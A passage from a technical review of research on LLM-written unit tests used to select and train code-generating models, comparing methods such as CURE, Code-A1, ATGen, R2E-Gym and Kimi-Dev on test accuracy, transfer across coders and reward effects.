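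Clustered errors could help transfer between model families if the tester has learned to catch the common mistakes, or hinder it if the tester makes them itself. The study compares models with humans and doesn't show which effect is larger when one model tests another's code.

On MBPP+, the Llama-based tester CodeRM-8B helps GPT-3.5 more than Llama3-70B, by 5.43 points against 3.11, although their one-program scores are similar (70.5% and 69.3%). This rough comparison gives no sign that a coder from another family is at a disadvantage, but GPT-3.5 may have written more varied programs, leaving more room for selection. On the same benchmark, CodeT's method with tests from Llama3.1-70B raised Llama3-70B's score by 0.57 points and lowered GPT-3.5's by 0.61.

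None of these studies varies the model family while holding the tester's quality fixed. A suitable experiment would use two testers from different families whose tests are equally accurate and equally good at catching a common set of bugs. Each tester would score the same programs, written by coders from both families. The coders should be about equally strong and have similar room for improvement. If shared training is a problem, each tester should do relatively worse on programs from its own family's coder.

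*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that model lineage had a large effect with a different kind of reward model, one that reads a response and scores it. It tested 113 of these for best-of-16 selection and 17 for reinforcement learning, always with responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT. A reward model's benchmark score predicted its success in selection well. In training, however, some high-scoring reward models helped little or not at all if they came from a different starting model than the model being trained.

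The result concerns lineage within one model family, since Tulu 3 and the mismatched Llama 3.1 Instruct model share the same Llama base. Coding was only a small part of the evaluation. A tester's reward depends on a program's output rather than its wording or style, so it may be less sensitive to lineage, though good selection results alone wouldn't establish that.

### When the tester reads faulty code

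An unrelated tester offers less protection if it reads the coder's program, because the coder's mistake is then in the prompt. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen studied this in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), using 11 models from six developers and real bugs in open-source Java projects. They call a test "misguided" if it passes on the faulty code but fails on the corrected version.

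One bug was in a Java method that should treat two identical pieces of text as equal even if they are stored in different types of object. The faulty version returned "false" for two such copies of "abc". After reading this code, a model wrote a test that expected "false".

Zhao and colleagues found that a model wrote more misguided tests, and fewer that caught the bug, when shown the faulty code than when shown the corrected code. The model did better when it first described what the code was meant to do and then wrote tests from that description alone. Adding the description but leaving the faulty code in the prompt was not enough to solve the problem.

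The UTGen experiments show why researchers still let test generators read code. On the subtle bugs, asking the untrained 32B model for a test that would break the program raised the rate at which it exposed the bug from 25% to 52%. The untrained 7B model improved from 26% to 40%, but the accuracy of its expected outputs fell from 57% to 41%. Prasad and colleagues attribute such losses to harder inputs, though misguidance from the faulty code could also have contributed. UTGen's training restored the 7B model's accuracy to 58% and raised its exposure rate slightly, to 42%.

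### FixAudit's code-reading auditor

*An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) extends the code-reading approach with FixAudit, which trains one model in two roles. The "Fixer" repairs programs, and the "Auditor" reads a repaired program and writes tests to expose its remaining bugs.

One example is the problem of finding the smallest light radius that illuminates a whole street. A faulty program checks the gaps between the lanterns and the gap at the right end, but omits the gap at the left end. For a street of length 10 with lanterns at 8 and 9, it outputs 1 instead of 8. A tester that detects the missing check can place the lanterns far to the right, while a black-box tester would have to generate that case without seeing the program.

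The Auditor earns nothing for a test whose expected output is wrong. For a correct test, it earns 0.5 points if the repaired program fails the test, and another 0.5 for each of the same Fixer's alternative repairs that fails. This rewards tests that catch common mistakes, but all the mistakes still come from one coder.

The finished 7B system solved 34.7% of tasks on average across four benchmarks, compared with 30.0% when the Auditor saw only the task description. Its tests had the right expected output 75.6% of the time on APPS, a set of competition problems, and 70.8% on CodeContests. Of these correct tests, 17% on APPS and 45% on CodeContests exposed a bug.

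Tang and colleagues built a version of FixAudit with Llama-3-8B, raising its average accuracy from 4.6% to 11.2%. The method worked with this second model family, but they retrained the whole system from that model. They did not test whether a trained Auditor can find bugs in programs from another coder, including one from a different model family.

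## Other kinds of programming task

The experiments with co-trained testers varied the coder but used similar tasks, nearly all of them short, self-contained problems that call for a single program. Professional programmers spend much of their time changing existing software, where tests look quite different, so a tester that works with a new coder may still fail on a new kind of task.

CURE covers an especially narrow range of tasks. Wang and colleagues drew the 4,500 training problems and 200 of the evaluation problems from the same pool of CodeContests problems, all with a difficulty level of 2 or lower. The other four benchmarks come from different sources, but the tester receives the same plain-text format in all of them, even though MBPP and parts of LiveBench and LiveCodeBench originally asked for Python functions. This format can't express some ordinary tests, such as checking whether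 a function raises the right error or leaves a list unchanged.

### Test accuracy on the five benchmarks

The table gives the percentage of generated tests with the right expected output, before and after co-training.

| Benchmark | 4B, before | 4B, after | 7B, before | 7B, after | 14B, before | 14B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 36.8 | 84.6 | 26.5 | 54.8 | 27.8 | 73.3 |
| MBPP | 76.5 | 83.3 | 35.8 | 79.4 | 72.8 | 91.6 |
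| LiveCodeBench | 50.9 | 86.8 | 28.6 | 57.7 | 35.7 | 81.4 |
| CodeContests | 43.6 | 72.2 | 26.7 | 62.6 | 43.8 | 86.0 |
| CodeForces | 54.1 | 65.8 | 18.9 | 45.6 | 20.7 | 82.3 |

After training, the 4B and 7B testers are least accurate on CodeForces, which has the hardest problems. The 4B tester is 21 points less accurate there than on LiveCodeBench. The standard errors on CodeForces are between 2 and 4 points, so chance can't explain the gap. But the 14B tester is more accurate on CodeForces than on LiveBench or LiveCodeBench.

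Programming ability doesn't explain the difference, since the 4B model solves 30.9% of the CodeForces problems with one program and the 14B model only 12.1%. The 14B model may have learned to pick inputs whose answers it can work out even when it can't solve the problem. It trained for 350 steps, compared with 50 for the 4B model, but the 7B model also trained for 350 and improved much less. The 4B model's reward also favoured short responses. Before training, its CodeForces tests were the longest, at about 7,300 tokens each, so pressure to be brief may have reduced accuracy most on CodeForces. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

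The 4B model's tests were still useful despite their lower accuracy. When the model used them to choose among 16 of its own programs, it gained 9.3 points on CodeForces, more than on any other benchmark. The problems are hard enough that selection can raise scores a lot, and tests that are right two-thirds of the time can still achieve part of that gain.

The accuracy figures also depend on which programs supply the right answers. CodeContests and MBPP come with solutions. For the other three benchmarks, Wang and colleagues used programs written by QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, that passed all the ground-truth tests. They gave the model at most three tries per problem. The measurement presumably excludes problems that QwQ-32B couldn't solve, in which case the accuracy of tests for the hardest problems is unknown.

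Wang and colleagues also report results for what they call "agentic coding". They tested ReasonFlux-Coder-14B in three more elaborate procedures, two of which have the model revise its programs after seeing test results, and report an average gain of 8.1 points over the untrained model. The problems still came from LiveBench, and the same model wrote both the programs and the tests, so these results don't show that the claim holds for another kind of task or another coder.

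### Where a fixed expected output fails

All these tests compare a program's output with one expected text. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that selection can fail when tests are inaccurate, when the problem is ambiguous, or when only two outputs are possible. Tasks with several valid answers and tasks that need large inputs also cause problems. The examples below are illustrative and don't come from their experiments.

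Suppose a task asks for any two numbers in a list that add up to 10. For the list 3, 7, 4, 6, both "3 7" and "4 6" are valid. If the tester gives "3 7" as the expected output, a correct program that searches from the end of the list and prints "4 6" fails. The margin was calculated on the assumption that a correct program passes every correct test, which doesn't hold here. If correct programs matched the expected output on only half of the valid tests, and CURE's other error rates stayed the same, the margin at 70% test accuracy would fall from 0.42 to about 0.07. The fall would be smaller if wrong programs also matched less often.

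Programming contests usually judge tasks that have several valid answers with a checker, a small program that accepts any of them. CURE's tester doesn't write checkers. If the ground-truth tests also contain a single fixed answer, training labels a program that prints a different valid answer, such as "4 6", as wrong and rewards the tester for rejecting it.

Wrong programs pass too easily on yes-or-no tasks. If the task is to identify primes, a program that always prints "no" passes every test with a composite number. Incorrect tests also do more damage, because any program that is wrong on the same input will match the test's wrong answer. Assuming that the program and the tester make mistakes independently, the margin at 70% test accuracy and CURE's rate of false acceptance would be about 0.25 instead of 0.42. At 50% accuracy it would be zero.

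A tester that works out answers by reasoning in text also can't write tests with large inputs, for a different reason. A program might count the pairs of numbers in a list that add up to zero by checking every pair. With 10 numbers it checks 45 pairs and finishes at once. With 200,000 numbers it checks about 20 billion, which would exceed any normal contest time limit. A test that exposes this needs a very long list and the right count for it, and the tester can supply neither. Three of the generated tests that Wang and colleagues print as examples use lists of four, five and ten numbers. Tests this small can show that a program gives wrong answers, but hardly ever that it is too slow.

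If a task statement is ambiguous, the tester may be unable to tell which answer is right. For example, if the task is to print the average of some numbers rounded to the nearest whole number, the answer for 2 and 3 could be 3, as most schools teach, or 2, as Python's round function gives. A tester that settles on one reading will reject programs that follow the other, even if the task's author intended the other.

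### What a repository test needs

In a software repository, the task is usually to fix a reported problem, called an issue, by writing a patch, a set of changes to the existing files. In one issue, aiohttp, a Python library for web servers, raises an error when a route name contains both dots and colons, such as "test.test:test", although it should accept the name. A test of the fix has to import the right parts of aiohttp, define a small function to handle requests, create a route with that name and register it. The test passes if no error occurs, so there is no output text to compare.

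The example comes from *R2E-Gym*, in which Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) built a collection of more than 8,100 such tasks. Some repositories need far more preparation before a test can check anything. For Django, a framework for building websites, the researchers give their test writer sample code that chooses settings, configures a database, starts the framework, defines a type of record, creates the tables and fills in two rows. Programmers call this kind of preparation a fixture.

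Jain, Synnaeve and Rozière (2024) measured how much harder it is to write tests for repository code in *TESTGENEVAL*, a separate project. They asked models to write complete sets of tests for 1,210 files from 11 Python repositories. The best model, GPT-4o, wrote tests that ran 35.2% of the code's lines on average and caught 18.8% of planted bugs. On TestEval, a benchmark of self-contained programs, top models reached nearly 100% of lines. Current models would presumably do better on both measures in repositories. The study also found that a model's TestEval score only weakly predicted its score on repository files, so skill at testing short problems may be a poor guide to how well a tester would do in a repository.

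Patches from different agents (models that explore the repository, edit files and run commands over many steps) add a further difficulty. If an issue asks for an option to switch off a warning, one agent may call the option "quiet" and another "silent". A test written for one name fails the other patch, even if both names are reasonable. The task again has several valid outputs, and a tester trained with one agent could wrongly fail another's patches.

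### R2E-Gym's testing agent

*R2E-Gym* comes closest to the transfer examined here. Jain, Singh and colleagues trained a testing agent and a separate editing agent, then used the testing agent to choose among the editing agent's patches. The testing agent reads the issue, looks at the repository's existing tests, runs commands and writes a script of 10 tests.

The two agents did not learn from each other, so this is transfer without co-training. The researchers fine-tuned the testing agent on 2,203 recorded attempts by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write tests, and the editing agent on 3,321 successful attempts by the same model to solve tasks. Both agents also started from 32B Qwen coding models, so they are closely related.

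The evaluation used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues with hidden tests. For each issue, the editing agent wrote 26 patches and the testing agent wrote seven test scripts. The system first kept the patches that passed the most regression tests (the repository's own tests, which check that existing features still work), then chose the one that passed the most generated tests. The researchers also trained a verifier that reads the editing agent's work and estimates the chance that the patch is correct, without running any code.

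| How the system chose a patch | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| one attempt, no choice | 34.4% |
| regression tests and the testing agent's tests | 43.7% |
| verifier alone | 42.8% |
| verifier and regression tests | 47.4% |
| verifier, regression tests and Agentless tests | 48.8% |
| verifier, regression tests and the testing agent's tests | 51.0% |
| perfect choice among the 26 patches | 64.4% |

Choosing by tests alone raised the score by 9.3 points, about a third of what a perfect choice would have added. Some of that gain came from the regression tests, which the repository's developers wrote. When the verifier was also used, regression tests added about 4.5 points, and the testing agent's tests added another 3.6 points (18 issues).

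Agentless, an earlier system, prompts a model with no special training to write tests in a fixed sequence of steps. Replacing its tests with the testing agent's gained 2.2 points, or 11 issues. Training may not account for all of that gain, because the testing agent can also explore the repository and run its tests before submitting them.

The researchers also examined why the tests didn't help more. For most issues, fewer than 20% of the tests separated the best correct patches from the best incorrect ones, so most tests produced ties. Many didn't reproduce the problem, since they passed on the original faulty code, and many others failed even on the correct patch, mainly because they had bugs. On a small share of issues, up to 10% of the tests were "toxic", meaning that an incorrect patch passed them and the correct ones failed. More tests still helped: with 16 patches per issue, five more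 runs of the testing agent raised the score from 47.6% to 49.3%, while five more patches raised it only to 48.4%.

### Other agents and other verifiers

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes a different agent, trained from Qwen3-32B using only reinforcement learning. The agent solved 42.2% of the SWE-bench Verified issues with one attempt and 59% when a selection procedure chose among several attempts. According to Blockchain.News' report on *DeepSWE*, the procedure, like *R2E-Gym*'s, combined running tests with a verifier that doesn't run code. The gain of about 17 points came from the two together, so it doesn't show how much a test writer contributed, let alone a co-trained one.

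*SWE-World* (2026) is a clearer case of reuse, though of a verifier rather than a test writer. Its coding agent, SWT-32B, solved 55.0% of the issues with one patch. Using R2E-Gym's 14B verifier to choose among eight patches raised this to 59.4%, with nearly all the improvement coming from the first five patches. SWE-World's own 32B verifier, which predicts a test report without running the tests, raised it to 68.2%, three times the gain. R2E-Gym's verifier is smaller, but OpenHands' 32B verifier reached only 59.6%, so size alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

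### Kimi-Dev's test writer

*Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang et al., 2025) trains a 72B model to fix bugs and write tests in the same reinforcement learning run. This is co-training in a loose sense, since one model improves in both roles, but neither role's reward depends on the other's output. A patch gets a reward of 1 if it passes all the ground-truth tests and 0 otherwise. A test gets a reward of 1 if it fails on the original code and passes after the correct patch is applied.

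Unlike CURE's tester, Kimi-Dev's test writer gets no extra reward for catching more wrong programs. A test that checks only that a function no longer crashes can earn the full reward, even if it would accept a patch that stops the crash by returning the wrong result. Yang and colleagues report occasional tests that earned the reward without properly covering the reported bug.

To solve an issue, the model writes 40 patches and 40 tests. The system discards tests that don't fail on the original code. Each remaining test sits in a file that may also contain older tests, so the system runs the whole file before and after applying each patch. It then scores the patch:

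score = (failures the patch fixes ÷ all original failures) + (passes the patch preserves ÷ all original passes)

Suppose the test files together produce 20 failures and 100 passes on the original code. A patch that fixes 15 failures and preserves 98 passes scores 0.75 + 0.98 = 1.73. A patch that fixes 18 failures but preserves only 70 passes scores 0.90 + 0.70 = 1.60, so the system chooses the first patch.

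On SWE-bench Verified, the share of issues solved rose from 48.0% with one patch and one test to 60.4% with 40 of each. Three patches and three tests solved more issues than a majority vote among 40 patches. But at least one of 30 patches was correct for 73.8% of the issues, so selecting patches with the tests achieved less than half of the possible gain. Yang and colleagues conclude that the test writer could be improved.

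*Kimi-Dev* trains the roles together but tries the tests only on Kimi-Dev's own patches. *R2E-Gym* uses separate agents and doesn't co-train them. Neither experiment therefore shows whether a co-trained tester would work on another agent's patches in repository tasks.

### A warning from code repair

Different tasks can also involve different kinds of bugs. Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, using a model that plants bugs and then fixes them. The model writes no tests, so the results apply to co-trained testers only by analogy.

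The model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, starts from a correct Python function and introduces a bug that makes at least one existing test fail. It then tries to fix the bug four times. The reward for a bug is 1 if one, two or three of the repairs succeed, and -0.2 if all or none do. The reward for a repair is 1 if it passes every test. As the model gets better at fixing bugs, it has to introduce harder ones, but the reward doesn't require them to resemble real mistakes.

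For the evaluation, the researchers prepared four faulty versions of each of 127 other functions that differed only in who or what produced the bug. The table shows the percentage of bugs repaired. The last method, anchored self-play, also trains on 900 reference bugs from the same four kinds of source and rewards the model for planting similar ones.

| Source of the bug | Untrained | Self-play | Anchored self-play |
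|---|---|---|---|
| people | 58.3 | 63.7 | 65.0 |
| people editing a model's program | 30.8 | 31.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7.1 | 8.7 | 21.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.0 | 12.6 | 21.3 |

Choi and colleagues say that ordinary self-play makes the model worse at fixing human bugs, but their evidence for a late decline is better than their evidence for an overall loss. The table shows a gain, while the training curves show performance on human bugs rising early and later falling. With DeepSeek-Coder as the starting model, self-play ended slightly below the untrained model (50.8% against 51.6%), a difference of about one bug. In another comparison in the paper, self-play scores only 31.7% on human bugs, which is hard to reconcile with 63.7% unless the two figures come from different points in training.

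A co-trained tester could drift in a similar way if its partner's mistakes grew less like those of other coders. The risk should be smaller in CURE, because the coder is trained to write correct programs and gets no reward for an unusual bug. If drift did occur, adding wrong programs from other coders to the tester's training might help, as the reference bugs did here. Choi and colleagues saw improvement with as few as 50 reference bugs.

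The researchers' other baselines suggest that changing the kind of task may matter more than changing the collection of problems. Self-play also raised the repair rate on DebugBench, a separate set of faulty programs, from 55.0% to 58.7%. When they instead trained the same starting model to write programs, its writing score rose from 21.7% to 31.8%, but its repair rate fell from 58.3% to 55.8% on human bugs and from 7.1% to 2.9% on Qwen's bugs.

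## Training another coder on the tester's rewards

A tester's mistakes do more harm in training than in selection, because they change the coder that writes the next batch of programs. Wang and colleagues, *Code-A1*, and *ATGen* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) each report training a new coder on tests from a tester that had already finished its own training. All three report good results, but their experiments differ in ways that affect how to interpret those results.

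### How test scores become weight updates

Training uses every program's score, whereas best-of-N selection uses only the highest. *Code-A1* and ATGen use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which subtracts the batch's average score from each program's score and divides the result by the batch's standard deviation. CURE also normalises its rewards. Training then makes the coder more likely to write programs with a positive result.

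Suppose a coder writes 16 programs for a task. Four are correct and pass 12 of the 16 tests, four have a subtle bug and pass 11, and eight have crude bugs and pass 3. Choosing the program that passes the most tests gives a correct one. In training, however, the correct programs score +1.11, the subtly wrong ones +0.88 and the crude ones −1.00, so the update encourages the subtle bug almost as strongly as the correct solution.

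Ground-truth tests can produce the same pattern, and further training can correct it. Once the coder has stopped writing the crude programs, the subtly wrong ones fall below the average and score −1. This only works if some tests expose the subtle bug. Otherwise, the subtly wrong programs score the same as the correct ones, and the reward doesn't discourage the bug. If the tester makes the same mistake as the coder, the wrong programs can score higher than the correct ones, and training then makes the correct ones rarer.

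Dividing by the standard deviation also gives a narrow lead as much weight as a wide one. If 15 correct programs pass 12 tests each and one wrong program passes 13 because it shares some of the tester's errors, the wrong program scores +3.87 and each correct one scores −0.26. The scores would be the same if the wrong program passed all 16 tests.

Some of the tester's errors do little harm. A mistaken test that every program fails lowers all the scores equally, so subtracting the average cancels the effect. Mistakes that favour different wrong answers on different tasks should also partly cancel over many steps. A misreading that the tester repeats across tasks is more harmful because it pushes the coder's weights in the same direction each time, so the coder makes the same error more often.

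### CURE's experiment

Wang and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for 150 steps each, one with tests from ReasonFlux-Coder-4B as the reward and the other with ground-truth tests. They describe the improvements as comparable in first-try coding accuracy, the accuracy of the tests each trained model writes, and best-of-16 accuracy using the model's own programs and tests.

Wang and colleagues present the gains in a chart and give no numbers in the text. Their main 14B model, which started from the same model and trained on ground-truth tests for 350 steps, gives a rough idea of the gain to expect. Its first-try accuracy rose by an average of 6.3 percentage points across the five benchmarks. If training on the tester's rewards lost a fifth of a gain that size, the difference would be little more than one point. Results that close could easily be called "comparable", particularly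 for best-of-16 accuracy, which the team measured only once per benchmark for its main models.

The coder is larger than the tester but a much weaker programmer, scoring 33.5% on LiveCodeBench against the tester's 74.9%. It probably stayed far behind throughout the run, since the main 14B model reached only 40.5% after its 350 steps. So the result doesn't show that a tester can keep improving a coder that has caught up with it.

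Wang and colleagues also don't describe a run that used tests from the untrained Qwen3-4B or from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct itself, so it isn't clear how much of the gain depends on co-training. The untrained Qwen3-4B was already far better at coding than the 14B model, and its tests might have been good enough to use as a reward.

### What the borrowed tests had to do

The 14B model's tests became more accurate in this run, whereas training only the coding role in a separate CURE experiment did not improve the model's tests. The 14B model therefore probably trained as both coder and tester, with ReasonFlux-Coder-4B's tests replacing the ground-truth tests. If so, the system used ReasonFlux-Coder-4B's tests to score the 14B model's programs and to decide which programs counted as correct when scoring the 14B model's own tests.

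Mistaken tests matter much more for labelling programs as correct or incorrect than for scoring them. A reward of one point for each test passed is still useful if a few tests are wrong, but CURE normally counts a program as correct only if it passes every ground-truth test. If generated tests replaced the ground-truth tests, one wrong test could cause a correct program to be labelled incorrect. On CodeContests, 72.2% of ReasonFlux-Coder-4B's tests were correct. If errors were independent, all the tests in a set of four would be correct 27% of the time, and all the tests in a set of 16 only 0.5% of the time. Errors probably cluster on difficult tasks, so flawless sets should be more common than that, but many sets would still contain a mistake.

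A single mistaken test would cause every correct program to be labelled wrong. If no program counts as correct, CURE's reward favours the tests that the fewest programs pass, and these may well be mistaken. Training on such rewards should make the 14B model's tests worse, yet Wang and colleagues report that the tests improved about as much as with ground-truth tests. This suggests that they used only a few borrowed tests per task or changed the rule for labelling programs. Their description of the run doesn't make clear whether they did either, and anyone repeating the experiment would need to know.

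### In what sense the training was label-free

Wang and colleagues call this "label-free" reinforcement learning because the 14B coder's reward did not use ground-truth tests. But the training still relied on labels indirectly, because ReasonFlux-Coder-4B had already learned to write tests using rewards based on ground-truth tests.

Whether the tester had trained on the same tasks also matters. Wang and colleagues describe only one training set, the 4,500 CodeContests problems, and don't say which tasks they used for the 14B model's run. If they reused those problems, every task in the run had ground-truth tests, and the tester may have already trained on many of those tasks with labels. Training a coder on new tasks that have no tests would be harder.

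The tester probably gains little from having seen the tasks before. Its prompt did not include the hidden ground-truth tests, which affected its weights only through the rewards, and the tester trained for only 50 steps. It also reached 72.2% accuracy on CodeContests problems outside the training set, so its skill extends to new problems of the same kind. The experiment would still be more convincing if the other coder had trained on tasks that the tester had never seen.

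### Code-A1's tests as a fixed reward

*Code-A1* reports a more detailed comparison using a smaller coder, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct. The researchers had different testers write tests for the training tasks, then trained the coder separately on each fixed set of tests. The table shows the percentage of tasks the coder solved with a single program, averaged over 32 attempts.

| Source of the tests | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench | Mean |
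|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (untrained coder) | 63.42 | 60.87 | 29.34 | 51.21 |
| untrained tester | 69.68 | 63.66 | 32.85 | 55.40 |
| tester fine-tuned on examples | 71.49 | 64.24 | 32.93 | 56.22 |
| dataset's tests | 71.15 | 63.30 | 34.23 | 56.23 |
| co-trained tester | 71.67 | 64.42 | 34.17 | 56.75 |
| live co-training | 72.69 | 63.33 | 34.82 | 56.95 |

Training the coder on fixed tests from the co-trained tester raises its mean score by 5.54 points. Tests from the untrained tester provide 4.19 of those points, fine-tuning the tester on examples adds 0.82, and co-training adds 0.53. Most of the benefit comes from having tests at all, as in *Code-A1*'s selection experiment.

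The co-trained tester's lead over the dataset's tests is only 0.52 points. On MBPP+, the untrained tester's tests produced a better coder than either the dataset's tests or live co-training, which is hard to explain except by chance. Averaging over 32 attempts reduces the noise from sampling programs but not the variation between training runs, and the table has only one result for each source. The table supports the claim that the co-trained tester's tests are about as good as the dataset's, but not that they are better.

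*Code-A1* calls the dataset's tests "human-annotated", but the training tasks come from KodCode, whose title describes it as a synthetic dataset. Models may therefore have written many of these tests, so the comparison is a poor guide to how the tester's tests compare with ones carefully written by humans.

Live co-training, in which the tester reads each new program and adapts its tests, beat the fixed tests by only 0.20 points. In this comparison, fixed tests provided 97% of the gain from live co-training, although *Code-A1* argues that they limit training because they can't adapt to the coder. Fixed tests are also simpler and cheaper for a developer, since the tester can generate them all before the coder's training begins.

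### Whether a reference solution corrected the tests

During co-training, *Code-A1* replaced wrong expected outputs with the reference solution's outputs. The paper doesn't make clear whether the researchers also corrected the tests in its fixed-test experiment. If they did, the experiment compares how well the testers choose inputs and provides no evidence about training on a tester's own expected outputs.

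The results suggest that the tests were corrected or filtered. On UnLeakedTestBench, 18.3% of single tests from the untrained 1.5B tester were correct, compared with 27.4% from the co-trained one. If accuracy was similar on the training tasks and the tests weren't corrected or filtered, the coder matched the results of training on the dataset's tests even though nearly three quarters of the tests behind its reward were wrong. That would be surprising, but it is possible because the margin can remain positive at such low accuracies.

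Even with uncorrected tests, this would be an easy case of transfer. The new coder started from the same checkpoint as the tester's original partner, so the two should have made similar mistakes at first. The tester had almost certainly trained on the same tasks too, because the score for the dataset's tests is identical to the one in *Code-A1*'s main experiment, which used the 9,688 KodCode problems.

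### How ATGen trains its tester

Li and colleagues started ATGen's testers from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They collected 3,000 problems from APPS and Codeforces and had GPT-4o-mini write faulty programs for them. This gave 16,822 problem-program pairs for training and 911 for evaluation.

ATGen's white-box tester reads the problem and a faulty program, reasons about them, and writes one input with its expected output. The reward has three equally weighted parts: one for following the required format, one for an expected output that matches the reference solution's, and one for a test that the faulty program fails. The tester earns the last part only if its expected output is correct.

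The adversarial part of the method makes the faulty programs harder to catch. After the tester writes a test, the system asks GPT-4o-mini for more solutions to the same problem. It looks for one that passes the tester's test but fails at least one human-written test, and uses that program in later training. The "adaptive" mode tries to replace a program only if the tester has already caught it, while the "unconditional" mode tries to replace every program.

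ATGen doesn't train the opponent model, GPT-4o-mini. It samples from GPT-4o-mini until a suitable mistake appears, so it doesn't co-train two models as CURE and *Code-A1* do. Suitable mistakes are fairly rare. Adversarial programs made up 17.1% of the total with up to 10 attempts per problem, and only 23.7% with up to 30.

Li and colleagues also asked GPT-4o-mini to write deliberately flawed programs that would pass the tester's test. This was cheaper but worked less well. In adaptive mode, the 7B tester trained on these programs wrote a correct test that exposed the bug 32.7% of the time, compared with 36.2% for one trained on naturally occurring mistakes. Li and colleagues suggest that deliberate bugs differ too much from real ones. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* raises a similar concern about self-play.

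The main results come from the 911 evaluation pairs:

| Tester | Right expected output | Right and exposes the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 26.6% | 14.4% |
| UTGen 7B | 31.8% | 16.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 41.2% | 23.4% |
| ATGen 7B, without harder programs | 71.6% | 34.0% |
| ATGen 7B, adaptive | 74.4% | 37.0% |

Reinforcement learning on the original faulty programs accounts for 19.6 of the 22.6 points that the 7B tester gained in the last column. The harder programs add only 3.0 points, about 27 of the 911 cases. UTRL's second round of training, with programs from an improved coder, also contributed fairly little. In both experiments, most of what the tester learned did not require increasingly difficult programs.

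The comparison with UTGen probably favors ATGen, because ATGen's training and evaluation problems came from the same two collections and its faulty programs all came from GPT-4o-mini. UTGen, by contrast, learned from bugs that a model had planted in correct programs.

### Accurate tests or difficult ones

The last column of the table measures the first term of the margin, p_u(1 − p01), for programs that the tester has read. Li and colleagues found this term hard to improve by changing the reward. They trained three versions of the tester without the harder programs:

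| Reward | Right expected output | Input exposes the bug | Right and exposes the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct output, plus any input that exposes the bug | 44.7% | 62.6% | 30.1% |
| only correct tests that expose the bug | 67.7% | 47.5% | 29.7% |
| all three parts of ATGen's reward | 65.6% | 47.1% | 30.3% |

A tester can look for inputs that break the program, but the right answers are then harder to work out. The two effects almost cancel, so all three versions end up at about 30%.

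The more accurate versions of the tester are probably safer for training another coder. The margin's second term, (1 − p_u)p00, grows with the share of tests that are wrong, which is 55% with the first reward and 32% with the second. If a wrong program passes 9.1% of incorrect tests, as in CURE's measurements, the term would be 0.050 with the first reward and 0.029 with the second. This difference is small, but it would grow if the tester and coder shared more mistakes.

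### ATGen in selection and training

Li and colleagues first used ATGen to select among programs for APPS problems. With 10 tests, ATGen selected a correct program for 35.0% of problems, compared with 30.67% for UTGen and 38.33% for an upper bound they label "Human Expert". ATGen closed a little over half the gap between UTGen and that bound. The percentages would fit a sample of 300 problems, in which case ATGen's lead over UTGen would be 13 problems.

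Using more than 10 tests brought little further improvement. Li and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which trains the tester to find one effective test at a time. Repeated attempts may then produce similar tests, whose results would be correlated and, as noted earlier, soon stop adding information.

Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was then trained as a coder with reinforcement learning, using tests from the 7B ATGen tester, UTGen 7B or Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was prompted to write tests but not trained to. On both APPS and Codeforces, the coder trained with ATGen's tests solved the largest share of problems. Because the three testers are the same size, this is evidence that tester quality matters in training.

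Li and colleagues conclude that a good tester can replace human-written tests in reinforcement learning. But they don't describe a run that used human-written tests as the reward, so the experiment shows only that ATGen's tests were better than two alternatives. They also didn't train a coder with the version of ATGen that had never seen the harder programs, so we don't know how much the adversarial method helps when ATGen's tests are used as rewards.

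The training curves help explain why the untrained tester did badly. The coder's total reward was the average of three scores, two for formatting and one for the share of tests passed. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's tests, the total levelled off at about 0.7 while both formatting scores were at their maximum of 1, so the coder must have been passing only about 10% of the tests (3 × 0.7 − 2 = 0.1). Many of those tests were probably wrong, since only 26.6% of this tester's tests were correct in the earlier evaluation.

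The reward was higher with ATGen's tests and kept rising, and Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the tests give a better learning signal. But a higher reward is weak evidence of that. A correct program fails every mistaken test, so even a perfect coder would pass only about 74% of the tests from a tester with ATGen's accuracy, and about 32% from one with UTGen's. Easier tests would also raise the reward. The coders' final scores on APPS and Codeforces are better evidence because they don't depend on the tests used as the reward.

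### Comparing the three experiments

| | CURE | *Code-A1* | ATGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester's starting model | Qwen3-4B | probably Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| Coder trained on its tests | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
| Which is the better programmer | tester, by far | probably about equal at the start | probably the tester |
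| Whose mistakes the tester learned from | its own | the same coder model's | GPT-4o-mini's |
| Reference answers in the tester's training | ground-truth tests | reference solutions | reference solutions and human-written tests |
| Length of the new coder's training | 150 steps | probably 111 steps | more than 50 steps |
| Result against the dataset's tests | "comparable" | 0.52 points higher | no comparison |

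In CURE and probably ATGen, the tester was a stronger programmer than the new coder. In *Code-A1*, both started from the same small model, but the tester's tests may have been corrected using a reference solution. So none of the three experiments shows that a tester using only its own answers can train an equally able or stronger coder.

All the testers and new coders are Qwen models. This matters because *RewardBench 2* found that some reward models that did well in selection were much less useful in training when they started from a different model than the one being trained. ATGen provides a limited test across families. Its tester learned from GPT-4o-mini's mistakes and then helped train a Qwen coder, so what it learned was evidently not specific to GPT-4o-mini, but the tester and the new coder were still from the same family.

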